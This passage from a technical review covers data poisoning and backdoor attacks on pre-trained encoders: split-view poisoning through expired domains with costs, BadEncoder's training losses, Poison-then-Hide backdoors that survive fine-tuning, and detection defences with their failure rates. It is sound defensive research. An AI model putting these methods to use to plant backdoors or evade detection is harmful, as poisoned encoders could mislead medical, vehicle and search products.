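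| Liu and colleagues | Backdoor | CIFAR10 | 500 | 96.5% |
| Saha and colleagues | Backdoor | 100 classes of ImageNet (about 130,000 pictures) | 650 | 9–29% |
| Li and colleagues | Backdoor | CIFAR10 | 500 | 62–85% |

False captions are by far the most efficient method. That attack poisoned only one pair in a million (three in 3 million), while the attacks on images alone poisoned between one picture in 200 and one in 100. The poisoned encoders did about as well as clean ones on ordinary pictures, so a routine accuracy test wouldn't reveal the poisoning.

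Liu and colleagues ran only ten trials per setting, so a rate of 80% means eight successes. Their backdoor patch covers about a tenth of each small picture, so a person would easily notice it. Saha and colleagues report counts of misdirected pictures. Their percentages in the table are the average counts for three training methods, divided by the 4,950 test pictures outside the target class.

In their abstract, Li and colleagues claim a success rate of at least 99%, which they reached by making the trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. Under their standard settings, CTRL reached 85.3% on CIFAR10 with SimCLR and only 20% to 39% on 100 classes of ImageNet. They also report 11% for PoisonedEncoder, but they seem to have tested the version meant for one chosen image as if it were a backdoor. The backdoor version did much better in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

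### Which products inherit the poison

One poisoned encoder can mislead several products. Liu and colleagues attacked three tasks at once: recognising objects, checking whether people wore face masks and classifying satellite pictures. With CIFAR10 as the pre-training data, each attack succeeded as often as it had alone. But they had to poison 1% of the data for each task, and the attacks succeeded less often when the three tasks shared a total of 1%. An attacker who wants to carry out targeted attacks on both the carmaker and the hospital therefore has to plant items for each.

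A backdoor may spread more widely but less predictably. Li and colleagues planted one in an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and built a CIFAR-10 classifier on it. The classifier was 55.7% accurate on ordinary pictures and 20.5% accurate on pictures with the trigger. When the downstream task didn't include the target class, the classifier tended to assign pictures with the trigger to related classes. A trigger tied to trucks, for example, led to answers of "bus" and "train". A backdoor designed for someone else could therefore harm the carmaker.

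Whether a backdoor works also depends on how a builder uses the encoder. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work on zero-shot classification but fail on a head trained on the same embeddings, and they couldn't explain why. Full fine-tuning reduced CTRL's success rate from 86.3% to 71.7% in one test and from 67.3% to 65.1% in another with a weaker trigger. Both tests used CIFAR10 for pre-training and fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to the hospital's X-rays.

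### Getting poisoned items into a web dataset

All these experiments start with the poisoned items already in the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could put them there. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone training on them has to download the pictures. Some of the domains have expired since the maintainers made the lists, and a new owner can serve different pictures from the same addresses. This is called *split-view poisoning* because the maintainers and later users see different pictures.

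LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million captioned pictures. In 2022, 0.71% of them were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the pictures (about 40,000) for no more than $60 a year, and at least 0.05% (about 200,000) for $1,000. New datasets were vulnerable too, because they take so long to collect. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of it, or roughly 750,000 pictures.

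An attacker who buys domains can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose pictures already have suitable ones. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures from domains that would cost $1,000 in total. In 60% of cases, the model gave the target picture the wrong label they had chosen. The experiment suggests that targeted poisoning of a web-scale encoder is affordable, but it didn't include a backdoor.

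People still download these lists, so buying a domain today can affect future encoders. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already attacked them this way, and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

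Text encoders can be poisoned through Wikipedia, which supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could predict when an article would be copied, and they reported this to Wikipedia.

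Carlini and colleagues recommended *cryptographic hashes* for lists of pictures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. If the maintainers publish a hash for every picture, the user can discard pictures that have changed. Carlini and colleagues say that six of the ten datasets they studied adopted these checks, and that their team supplied the hash-checking code to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

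Checking hashes discards many harmless pictures, because it rejects any that someone has merely resized or saved again. By August 2022, 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed noticeably since the release, apparently for harmless reasons. A strict check would have thrown away at least 45% of the dataset to stop an attack on perhaps 0.01% of it. Hashes also don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the maintainers first found it. A company that collects its own pictures, as Meta did from Instagram for DINOv3, avoids the expired domains, but account holders could still post poisoned pictures.

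### A fixed number or a fixed share?

The danger to large encoders depends heavily on whether the number of poisoned pictures an attacker needs grows with the dataset. Saha and colleagues poisoned 650 pictures, or 0.5% of their dataset. The same share of the 1,689 million Instagram pictures selected for DINOv3 would be about 8.4 million, more than most attackers could get into the dataset. But if 650 were enough for a dataset of any size, one person could post them, though a selection step that keeps one picture in ten would raise the number to post to about 6,500.

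Carlini and Terzis tested this with backdoors. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect barely changed when they increased the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million pairs but weaker at 2 and 3 million. The number of poisoned pairs needed for the full effect seems to rise with the size of the dataset, but much less than proportionally.

Their results for single pictures are less clear. Three poisoned pairs in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, but the same proportion in a larger dataset, 15 in 15 million, succeeded only 20% of the time. The two datasets also differ in content, which may explain part of the gap. The 2023 experiment needed at most 1,000 items in 400 million, but it doesn't show whether 50 would have been enough.

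For encoders trained on images alone, the evidence suggests that more clean data dilutes the poison. Saha and colleagues poisoned 650 pictures in a dataset with 100 classes, and the trigger caused 458 of 4,950 test pictures (9%) to be labelled "Rottweiler". With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they poisoned about 1,300 pictures, twice as many, in a dataset ten times as large, and the trigger caused 1,013 of 49,950 test pictures (2%) to be labelled "Rottweiler". The 2% understates the trigger's effect, because many other pictures with the trigger were labelled as similar breeds of dog, which the smaller test may have lacked.

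The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples needed stays fixed as the dataset grows comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The result may not carry over to encoders. A language model learns from each document separately, while contrastive training compares every item with the others in its batch, so the clean data could interfere more with the poison. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rely on a large dataset for protection.

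### Filtering out the poison

A provider can filter out pairs whose caption doesn't fit the picture. The LAION-400M team did this with CLIP, but in split-view poisoning the attacker replaces the picture after the check. Filtering again after the download should catch many of the cruder false captions. It won't catch a trigger added to a picture that fits its caption, and it doesn't work on pictures without captions.

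Liu and colleagues tried to find joined pictures by grouping those with similar pixels, because the same target picture appears in all of them. This filter worked until they varied the crops used in the joined pictures, and then it missed nearly all of them. Removing every joined picture would also discard harmless ones, which people often post. Other filters look for a repeated patch, the kind of trigger that *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) addresses, but CTRL doesn't use a patch.

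*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2024) compares backdoors in supervised and contrastive training. A supervised classifier learns the trigger faster than it learns what the pictures show, and the embeddings of poisoned pictures form their own cluster. Defenders can use either sign to find the poisoned pictures. In contrastive training, the loss on poisoned pictures fell at about the same pace as on clean ones, and the embeddings of poisoned pictures overlapped with those of the target class.

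The attack produces that overlap because it works by moving the trigger close to the target class. The earlier CTRL paper shows how much the overlap can hamper a detector. In a supervised classifier, an existing method caught 97% of pictures with a patch trigger and 66.5% of those with CTRL's kind of trigger, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Against CTRL itself, it caught 28% at the same rate.

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) later found that poisoned pairs in CLIP's training data have unusually few close neighbours in the embedding space, so standard outlier detection can find them. Cleaning 3 million pairs took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors. They also report that Conceptual Captions, the dataset Carlini and Terzis had used, already contained an accidental backdoor, which had passed into a published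 model. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of repairing poisoned encoders, had assumed that its copy of that dataset was clean.

This doesn't refute the argument by Li and colleagues. Many attacks on CLIP put the trigger on unrelated pictures and give them all captions for one class, which probably makes them stand out. CTRL instead uses real pictures of the target class. Attackers may not even need to add a trigger. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes a backdoor that responds to things already present in unaltered pictures, but its attacker controls the training, so it doesn't show that an outsider could plant one. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reports that contrastive training is also vulnerable on graphs and in federated learning, where many parties train one model together.

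### Changing how the encoder trains

A provider can also remove the part of training that the attack exploits. Liu and colleagues tried this against PoisonedEncoder, using CIFAR10 for pre-training and STL10 for the downstream task. Bagging, described earlier for labelled data, here uses 100 encoders pre-trained on small random samples.

| Training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on other pictures |
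|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 71.5% |
| Without random cropping | 10% | 39.1% |
| Bagging | 0% | 43.1% |

Both defences work, but they make the encoder too inaccurate to be useful. Stopping pre-training early also lowered both the attack's success and the encoder's accuracy. A milder change to the cropping, proposed in 2024 alongside the CorruptEncoder attack, takes both crops from the same small area so that they are more likely to show the same object, but it also made the encoder less accurate.

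Adding random noise to the training images offered a better trade-off against CTRL. Strong noise cut the attack's success rate to 16% and lowered accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, but weaker noise did little. However, the provider doesn't know how strong the attacker's trigger is, so it can't tell how much noise to add.

Masked prediction may be inherently safer because it doesn't pull two copies of a picture together. When Saha and colleagues attacked a masked autoencoder, the trigger misdirected an average of 82 pictures, compared with 461 to 1,442 for the three methods that pull copies together. But they fine-tuned all the weights of the masked autoencoder and kept the other encoders frozen, so the fine-tuning may have removed some of the backdoor. DINOv3 combines both kinds of training, and this experiment can't show how vulnerable the combination is.

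Researchers have designed ways to train CLIP safely on data in which some captions are false. RoCLIP, from 2023, regularly replaces each picture's caption with the most similar one from a random pool, which breaks the link between a poisoned picture and its false caption. In its developers' tests, this lowered the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%. SafeCLIP, from 2024, first trains on pictures and captions separately, then estimates which pairs belong together and directly matches only those. The same group reports that it lowered the success rate to 0% with no loss of accuracy. These tests used at most a few million pairs and attacks that weren't adapted to the defence, so the results may not hold for an encoder trained on billions. Only the provider can use such methods, and it would have to pre-train an existing encoder again to protect it.

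## Backdoors placed in the encoder's weights

Someone who releases an encoder, or republishes a clean one, can plant a backdoor without touching the pre-training data. They can change the weights, test the result and try again until the backdoor works, whereas a data poisoner usually gets one attempt and may never see the outcome. Changing the weights also takes little computing power. Each run of the attack in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) took between half an hour and six hours on one graphics processor, far less than it takes to pre-train a large encoder.

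A backdoor in an encoder does harm only if the products built on the encoder inherit it. Most early experiments tested products that kept the encoder frozen, the setting in which they inherit a backdoor most easily.

### How BadEncoder works

In BadEncoder, the attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$ and trains a modified copy $f'$. They need a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, and a set of ordinary unlabelled pictures. They also need a *reference image* $r$ of the class they want products to output, such as a photograph of a truck from the web. If $x$ is an ordinary picture, $x_e$ the same picture with the trigger, and $s$ the cosine similarity, training lowers the sum of three terms, each averaged over the pictures:

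$$L_0 = -s\big(f'(x_e), f'(r)\big), \qquad L_1 = -s\big(f'(r), f(r)\big), \qquad L_2 = -s\big(f'(x), f(x)\big)$$

- $L_0$ is low when pictures with the trigger get nearly the same embedding as the truck.
- $L_1$ is low when the truck keeps the embedding it had in the clean encoder, so that a head will probably still recognise it as a truck.
- $L_2$ is low when ordinary pictures keep their old embeddings, so that products stay accurate and nobody becomes suspicious.

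Each term has a minimum of −1. The clean encoder already scores −1 on $L_1$ and $L_2$, so training mainly has to lower $L_0$ without raising the other two. None of the terms involves a head or a label, so the attacker doesn't need the builder's training data.

Jia and colleagues planted a backdoor in an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10 and then trained an STL10 classifier on top of it. The classifier labelled 99.73% of pictures with the trigger as trucks. A classifier trained on the clean encoder labelled 10.38% of them as trucks, about the share of test pictures that show trucks. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger was 76.18% with the backdoored encoder and 76.14% with the clean one.

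They also removed each term in turn:

| Term removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| $L_0$ (triggered pictures resemble the reference) | 9.48% | 76.48% |
| $L_1$ (the reference keeps its embedding) | 59.15% | 75.85% |
| $L_2$ (ordinary pictures keep their embeddings) | 9.09% | 50.08% |

The last row may be surprising, since $L_2$ is meant to keep the encoder accurate. Without it, the classifier became so inaccurate that it misclassified the reference image and gave pictures with the trigger the same wrong label.

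The attack therefore depends on the choice of reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks. The first gave the 99.73% success rate above, while the other two gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier didn't recognise them as trucks. The attacker can't test photographs on the builder's classifier, but can use several at once. With all three, the success rate was 99.24%.

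The failed attempts probably did damage too. A rate of 0.23% is far below the 10% of pictures that show trucks, so the trigger must have made the classifier mislabel nearly all the real trucks. The attacker failed to control which wrong answer the classifier gave, but the carmaker would still have a sign reader that fails whenever the trigger appears.

### Published encoders and several products at once

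Jia and colleagues also planted backdoors in a SimCLR encoder published by Google and in OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. The table shows attack success rates, with the rate for the clean encoder in brackets.

| Encoder | Traffic signs | STL10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small SimCLR encoder, pre-trained on CIFAR10 | 98.6% (2.8%) | 99.7% (10.4%) | 99.1% (37.5%) |
| Google's SimCLR encoder, pre-trained on ImageNet | 98.9% (5.5%) | 100.0% (10.2%) | 99.9% (32.3%) |
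| CLIP with a trained head | 99.3% (5.4%) | 99.8% (10.0%) | 100.0% (20.8%) |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 99.8% (2.0%) | 100.0% (10.1%) | 100.0% (53.6%) |

Clean accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in eleven of the twelve cases. In the other, house numbers with the small encoder, it rose by almost eleven points, perhaps because the extra training improved the encoder for that task. Two of the zero-shot results matter little in practice, because CLIP without a trained head was only 30% accurate on traffic signs and 12% on house numbers before the attack.

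Lacking the original pre-training data hinders a republisher only slightly. When Jia and colleagues replaced the CIFAR10 pictures with 10,000 photographs of food, the attack still succeeded on 98.2% of STL10 pictures, 93.3% of traffic signs and 84.8% of house numbers.

One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues attacked all three tasks at once, giving each task its own reference image and its own trigger, a white, green or purple square. The attack success rate was 93.4% for traffic signs and 100% for the other two tasks. An attacker could therefore prepare one trigger for the carmaker and another for the hospital, provided both keep the encoder frozen.

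The photo library has no head, but it would probably inherit a backdoor too. A picture with the trigger gets an embedding close to the reference image's, so an advertiser who knew the trigger could make an advertisement appear in searches for wedding photographs. A dishonest provider could add the backdoor long after the library tested the service.

### Triggers that are harder to see

BadEncoder's white square covers about a tenth of the small pictures and a twentieth of the larger ones, so anyone who looks at an altered picture will notice it. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) makes the trigger much fainter. It trains a second network, a generator, to produce a different pattern for each picture. Training alternates between the generator and the encoder, so each adapts to the other.

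Some of DSBA's loss terms serve the same purpose as BadEncoder's. Others keep the altered picture looking like the original, or make the embeddings of altered pictures, as a group, resemble those of ordinary ones. BadEncoder's altered pictures form their own cluster in the embedding space, which a defender can look for.

Wang and colleagues tested DSBA on nine combinations of pre-training data and downstream task. It succeeded on 96.0% of pictures on average. For the combination of CIFAR10 and STL10 it succeeded on 96.8%, slightly less than the 99.73% that Jia and colleagues reported for BadEncoder on the same two datasets. However, DSBA's altered pictures look much more like the originals. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, DSBA scored 0.992 and BadEncoder 0.822.

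Wang and colleagues also compared DSBA with CTRL, the poisoning attack described earlier. CTRL's success rate averaged 53.8%, and its structural similarity score was 0.913. The comparison favours DSBA because CTRL was designed for an attacker who can only add images to the training data, whereas DSBA's attacker controls the training. CTRL's trigger was fainter than DSBA's on another measure of visual difference.

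As with evasion, a pattern computed separately for each picture is more practical for an attacker who uploads files than for one who targets road signs. A plain white square is easy to see but also easy to put on a sign as a sticker, although the BadEncoder experiments added it only digitally.

### Products the attacker didn't have in mind

In BadEncoder, the attacker chooses the target tasks in advance, but the trigger can also affect other tasks. Suppose the trigger gives every picture the embedding of a stop sign. If a hospital uses the same encoder without changing its weights, an X-ray with the trigger will get whatever label the hospital's classifier would give a stop sign. The attacker can't choose that label, but it will probably be the same for every X-ray with the trigger.

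Experiments on text encoders show this effect. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in the language models BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. In the main experiment, the attacker wanted the model to label any film review containing a trigger word, such as "Trump", as positive or negative, whichever the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded on over 99.9% of these reviews. Zhang and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained new heads for unrelated tasks.

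One of these tasks was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as companies, athletes and albums. When the backdoor in BERT was meant to have reviews classified as negative, the new classifier assigned 99.88% of entries with the trigger word to the class "animal", compared with 6% of the unaltered entries. With a backdoor meant to have reviews classified as positive, the trigger word had a smaller but still large effect on the answers. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects with the other three models.

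They regard this as a problem for the attacker, because people will soon notice a product that classifies every text containing a common name as being about animals. They also show that an attacker can reduce the side effects by training the encoder to ignore the trigger word in several other text tasks. This worked without knowledge of the tasks that builders would later choose. A careful attacker could therefore limit the backdoor to one kind of product, so that it would affect fewer products but be harder for other builders to notice.

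Much less is known about graph encoders. Jia and colleagues cite two attacks on graph classifiers that use a small group of linked nodes as the trigger. They leave extending BadEncoder to graph encoders for future research.

### When builders retrain only the last layers

A builder can adapt an encoder by retraining its last few layers and leaving the earlier ones unchanged. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes the Latent Backdoor, an attack on models adapted this way. It attacks a supervised classifier that builders adapt to new classes, but the same reasoning applies to an encoder.

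The attacker picks a layer and changes the weights up to that layer so that a picture with the trigger produces nearly the same output there as a picture of the target class. If the builder freezes those layers, the later ones act as a larger head. They receive nearly the same input for both pictures, so they will usually give the same answer, however the builder retrains them.

The attack succeeded on 96.6% of handwritten digits and on 100% of traffic signs, faces and irises. In the traffic-sign test, the original classifier classified German signs, and the builder adapted it to American ones by retraining two of its eight layers.

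The attacker wants the backdoor as early in the network as possible, so that it survives even if the builder retrains many layers. But success fell sharply when the backdoor had to work much before the last few layers. *Regula Sub-rosa* suggests that the attacker can get around this simply by publishing instructions that recommend which layers to freeze. Such advice is common and often sensible, so a builder has little reason to question it.

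### Why full fine-tuning sometimes fails to erase a backdoor

Full fine-tuning changes the layers that the attacker assumed would stay the same. Jin and colleagues report that the Latent Backdoor's success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the builder retrains every layer.

But fine-tuning doesn't aim to remove a backdoor. It changes the weights to improve the answers on the builder's own pictures, none of which contain the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that some neurons may respond only to the trigger, and that training on clean pictures then hardly changes their weights. In a simple network, each training step changes the weight on a connection by

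$$\Delta w = -\eta\, a\, \delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $a$ the output of the neuron at the start of the connection and $\delta$ a measure of how the loss depends on the neuron at the other end. If $a$ is zero for every clean picture, the weight doesn't change.

This explanation can't be complete, because the Latent Backdoor did disappear. Even if the neurons that detect the trigger stay the same, the layers after them may change so much that the trigger no longer produces the attacker's chosen output. How much they change depends on the task, and X-rays would probably require larger changes than the everyday pictures Lei and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

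### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues designed an attack to survive full fine-tuning. Its attacker guesses what kind of product a builder will make and collects some pictures for that kind of task. The attack then has three stages:

1. **Choosing the trigger.** The attacker imitates the builder's fine-tuning and looks for a faint pattern that should still work afterwards.
2. **Poisoning.** The attacker trains the encoder to respond to the pattern, and at the same time to do the expected task well.
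3. **Hiding.** The attacker trains the encoder to stop giving the chosen answer when the pattern appears, so that it seems harmless on release. The builder's own fine-tuning later brings the response back.

The second stage seems important for surviving fine-tuning. The better an encoder had learned the expected task during poisoning, the more often the attack tended to succeed later. Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then relies on the same features as the task, and fine-tuning preserves those features because the builder needs them. But learning the task isn't enough alone. Encoders poisoned by an earlier attack, Hibernated Backdoor, also learned it fairly well, but that attack's success rate stayed below 20% on the same pictures.

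Jin and colleagues measure success by the *flip rate*, the share of test pictures outside the target class that get the target label with the trigger but not without it. This excludes pictures that the classifier would have given the target label anyway.

They tested two tasks in which the builder's pictures differed from the attacker's or from those the product later received. In the first, the attacker used one collection of aerial photographs and the builder used another, UC Merced. The target label was "parking lot". In the second, the builder fine-tuned on images of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection, and the product then classified images from a fourth. The target label was "no tumour". The table shows average flip rates over five runs after full fine-tuning.

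| Encoder and task | Poison-then-Hide | Best earlier targeted attack | Latent Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, UC Merced | 87.46% | 17.93% | 0.14% |
| CLIP, UC Merced | 48.91% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| DINOv2, UC Merced | 39.74% | 5.29% | 0.87% |
| ResNet-50, Camelyon17 | 71.81% | 63.26% | 1.89% |
| DINOv2, Camelyon17 | 40.47% | 23.15% | 2.49% |

A backdoor can therefore survive full fine-tuning, but the highest flip rates are the weakest evidence about self-supervised encoders. They came from a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and a CLIP encoder that had received further training on labelled pictures. Only DINOv2 had been trained entirely without labels, and its flip rates were about 40%. That rate would still be a serious flaw in a hospital's product, since an attacker could make it miss about two tumours in five.

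On Camelyon17, an earlier attack did nearly as well as Poison-then-Hide with the ResNet-50, so full fine-tuning doesn't reliably erase older backdoors either. This may be because the task has only two classes, which means any trigger that makes the classifier wrong about a tumour produces the answer "no tumour". The UC Merced task has 21 classes, so a classification error would rarely produce "parking lot" by chance.

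Some of the success may also come from the trigger pattern alone, without the backdoor. In the first stage, the attacker looks for a pattern that misleads products fine-tuned from the clean encoder. Such a pattern is already a universal perturbation of the kind used for evasion, so it might work to some degree on products with an unmodified encoder. Testing the trigger on a product built from the clean encoder would show how much the changed weights add.

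The evidence that the backdoor lies dormant before fine-tuning is also weaker than it looks. In a test with a ResNet-50 and 45 classes of aerial photographs, the attack succeeded on 0.01% of pictures before fine-tuning and 87.05% afterwards. But before fine-tuning, the model classified only 2.1% of ordinary pictures correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve, so its failure to answer "parking lot", the target class, doesn't prove that the trigger had no effect on its embeddings. A better test would train a new head on the frozen encoder and then add the trigger to the pictures.

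### Which kinds of fine-tuning erase it

The attacker's guess about the task matters a great deal. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues prepared an encoder for reading house numbers and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both tasks use the same labels, but the images look very different.

| Builder's fine-tuning pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
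| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37% | 45.22% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.18% | 1.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.39% | 0.04% |

The backdoor may have survived fine-tuning on handwritten digits in the third case. The first two rows come from the same fine-tuned classifiers, yet the flip rate fell from 45% to 1% because the trigger didn't work on pictures that looked so different. Testing the third case's classifiers on house numbers would help to show whether the backdoor is still there. For a product that only ever receives handwritten digits, the practical result is the same either way.

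Fine-tuning erased the backdoor when the builder's data included trigger-free, correctly labeled copies of the pictures that the attacker had poisoned. In a test on aerial photographs, the flip rate was 99.64% when the builder had none of these pictures, 6.40% with three quarters of them and 0% with all of them. With a quarter or a half, the results varied so much between runs that the averages mean little. A builder is unlikely to have these pictures unless the builder and the attacker both took them from the same public dataset.

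Simply using more clean data didn't help much. When the builder had about 200 times as many house-number pictures as the attacker, the attack still succeeded on 55% of pictures. This ordinary attack success rate also counts pictures that already belonged to the target class.

Training fewer parameters gave almost the same result. Jin and colleagues adapted one backdoored encoder to pictures of house numbers with LoRA, which trains small added modules instead of the existing weights. They trained only 2.54% of the parameters, and the attack succeeded on 55% of pictures, compared with 54% after full fine-tuning. This was a single run with one small network, and other forms of partial fine-tuning may behave differently. Still, it suggests that builders can't count on adapters to erase a backdoor.

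The carmaker would almost certainly inherit a backdoor like BadEncoder's, because it keeps the encoder frozen. Zero-shot use gives no protection, and neither does retraining only the last layers if the backdoor lies in the earlier ones. The hospital retrains the whole encoder, which would probably erase a Latent Backdoor. It might also erase BadEncoder's, which likewise works by giving the trigger a chosen embedding, but Jia and colleagues tested only frozen encoders. If the attacker expects full fine-tuning, the hospital's best protection is to have an unusual task. Jin and colleagues point out that someone attacking a pneumonia detector can collect chest X-rays from public sources, and a detector for a rare disease would be much harder to prepare for.

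## Detecting and removing backdoors

A builder can check the encoder for a backdoor, check each picture for a trigger, or try to remove the backdoor from the weights. The carmaker and the hospital can do all three because they have the weights, but the photo library can only study the embeddings it buys. Few builders have the pre-training data or know what the trigger looks like.

Older defences often assume that the defender has more than this. According to *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), DECREE, the first method for checking a whole encoder, uses part of the pre-training data, and DeDe, a newer method for checking single pictures, works well only if the defender's own pictures resemble that data. *BackdoorIDS* itself needs only the encoder and the picture. Two other defences, both led by Tuo Chen, rely on public models. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds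 each picture from its embedding, and *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder with independent ones.

| Defence | Question | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Is this encoder backdoored? | Weights and ordinary pictures |
| CLIP-Inspector | Is this CLIP model backdoored, and can it be repaired? | Weights and pictures, which can be unrelated to the task |
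| DeDe | Does this picture carry a trigger? | Embeddings, and clean pictures for training a decoder |
| BackdoorIDS | Does this picture carry a trigger? | Embeddings of about 190 masked copies of the picture |
| DEFUSE | Does this picture carry a trigger? | Embeddings, ordinary pictures, an image generator and a reference encoder |
| Platonic Defense | Does this picture carry a trigger, and what should its embedding be? | Embeddings, ordinary pictures and, by default, two reference encoders |
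| Fine-pruning | Can the backdoor be removed? | Weights and clean pictures |
| MIMIC | Can the backdoor be removed? | Weights, clean pictures and a reference encoder |
| Weight symmetry | Can the backdoor be removed? | Weights and a small set of clean data |
| Mudjacking | Can the backdoor be removed? | Weights and a picture that has set off the backdoor |

The four methods that check single pictures need no labels, and the photo library could use any of them.

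### Searching for the trigger

With a backdoor like BadEncoder's, adding one small patch to almost any picture gives it the same embedding. A small patch shouldn't have this effect on a clean encoder. *Trigger inversion* searches for such a patch by stamping a trial pattern on many pictures, embedding them, and adjusting the pattern and the area it covers until the embeddings match.

Jin and colleagues ran DECREE as part of a test of seven defences against their Poison-then-Hide attack. Apart from a small term that favours smooth shapes, their version minimises

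$$A + 10\max(0,\; 0.99 - s),$$

where $A$ is the share of the picture that the pattern covers and $s$ is the average cosine similarity between the stamped pictures' embeddings. If $s$ is only 0.89, the second term equals 1, which is as costly as covering the whole picture. The search therefore makes the embeddings agree first and then shrinks the pattern. If it ends with a pattern covering less than 10% of the picture, DECREE reports a backdoor.

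The method needs no labels and no knowledge of the products built on the encoder. But it looks for a small patch, while Poison-then-Hide changes pixels across the image by at most 8/255 each. Such a pattern has $A$ close to 1, however faint it is. The attack's hiding stage also leaves less for the search to find.

DECREE flagged none of the five released ResNet-50 encoders and none of the five aerial-photograph classifiers fine-tuned from them. Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for a separate patch for each class of a finished classifier, flagged one of the five classifiers. It probably did so by chance, since the attacker's class wasn't among the five it ranked as most suspicious.

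CLIP-Inspector did much better. It was originally for CLIP models adapted by training the text prompts, and Jin and colleagues modified it for full fine-tuning. It reconstructs triggers using pictures from outside the task, then uses one to repair the model. It flagged all five attacked CLIP models, and the repair cut the attack success rate from about 60% to 2.15%, while accuracy stayed at 95%. With 45 classes, a classifier that ignored the trigger would still give the attacker's label to about 2% of pictures.

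The test included only attacked models, so it doesn't show how often CLIP-Inspector would wrongly flag a clean one. The method also works only for CLIP. The released encoders had classified only about 2% of aerial photographs correctly, so the 95% accuracy shows that Jin and colleagues repaired models that had already been fine-tuned. A hospital could repair its own system this way, but the experiment doesn't show that the company could repair the shared encoder before anyone fine-tunes it.

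### Covering the picture piece by piece

BackdoorIDS relies on the trigger dominating the embedding. Covering parts of a triggered image hardly changes its embedding while enough of the trigger remains visible. Once the trigger stops working, the embedding jumps towards that of the image's real content. A clean image's embedding changes more steadily as parts of it are covered.

The method divides a picture into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order. It embeds only the first three quarters of the resulting pictures, because nearly blank pictures give erratic embeddings even without a trigger. It then groups the embeddings using a radius equal to the average distance between the first five, multiplied by a chosen factor. If that average is 0.001 and the factor is 50, the radius is 0.05, so a jump of 0.3 would split the embeddings into two groups. The method flags any original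 picture whose embeddings form more than one group.

Huang and colleagues tested this on four attacks. DRUPE is a variant of BadEncoder that makes the embeddings of pictures containing the trigger resemble those of ordinary pictures. BadCLIP optimises its trigger for CLIP, and BadVision attacks the encoders inside language models using a faint pattern over the whole picture.

| Attack | Encoder | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
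|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP (ResNet-50) | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP (transformer) | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | CLIP inside LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The catch rates are high, and some of the missed pictures were harmless. With DRUPE, the trigger worked on only 49% of them. But the false alarms would make the method hard to use in a car. In the DRUPE test, 5% of the traffic signs carried the trigger, and only 523 of the 2,661 flagged signs were among them. If one sign in 10,000 carried a trigger, there would probably be well over a thousand false alarms for every real one. Huang and colleagues report that measuring the starting distance over more than five embeddings can bring false alarms close to zero, with a smaller loss in the catch rate. The default setting may therefore be a poor choice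 for rare attacks.

The main obstacle for the photo library is cost. At Clarifai's price of $3.20 per 1,000 queries, about 190 embeddings for each picture would cost about 60 cents.

### Rebuilding a picture from its embedding

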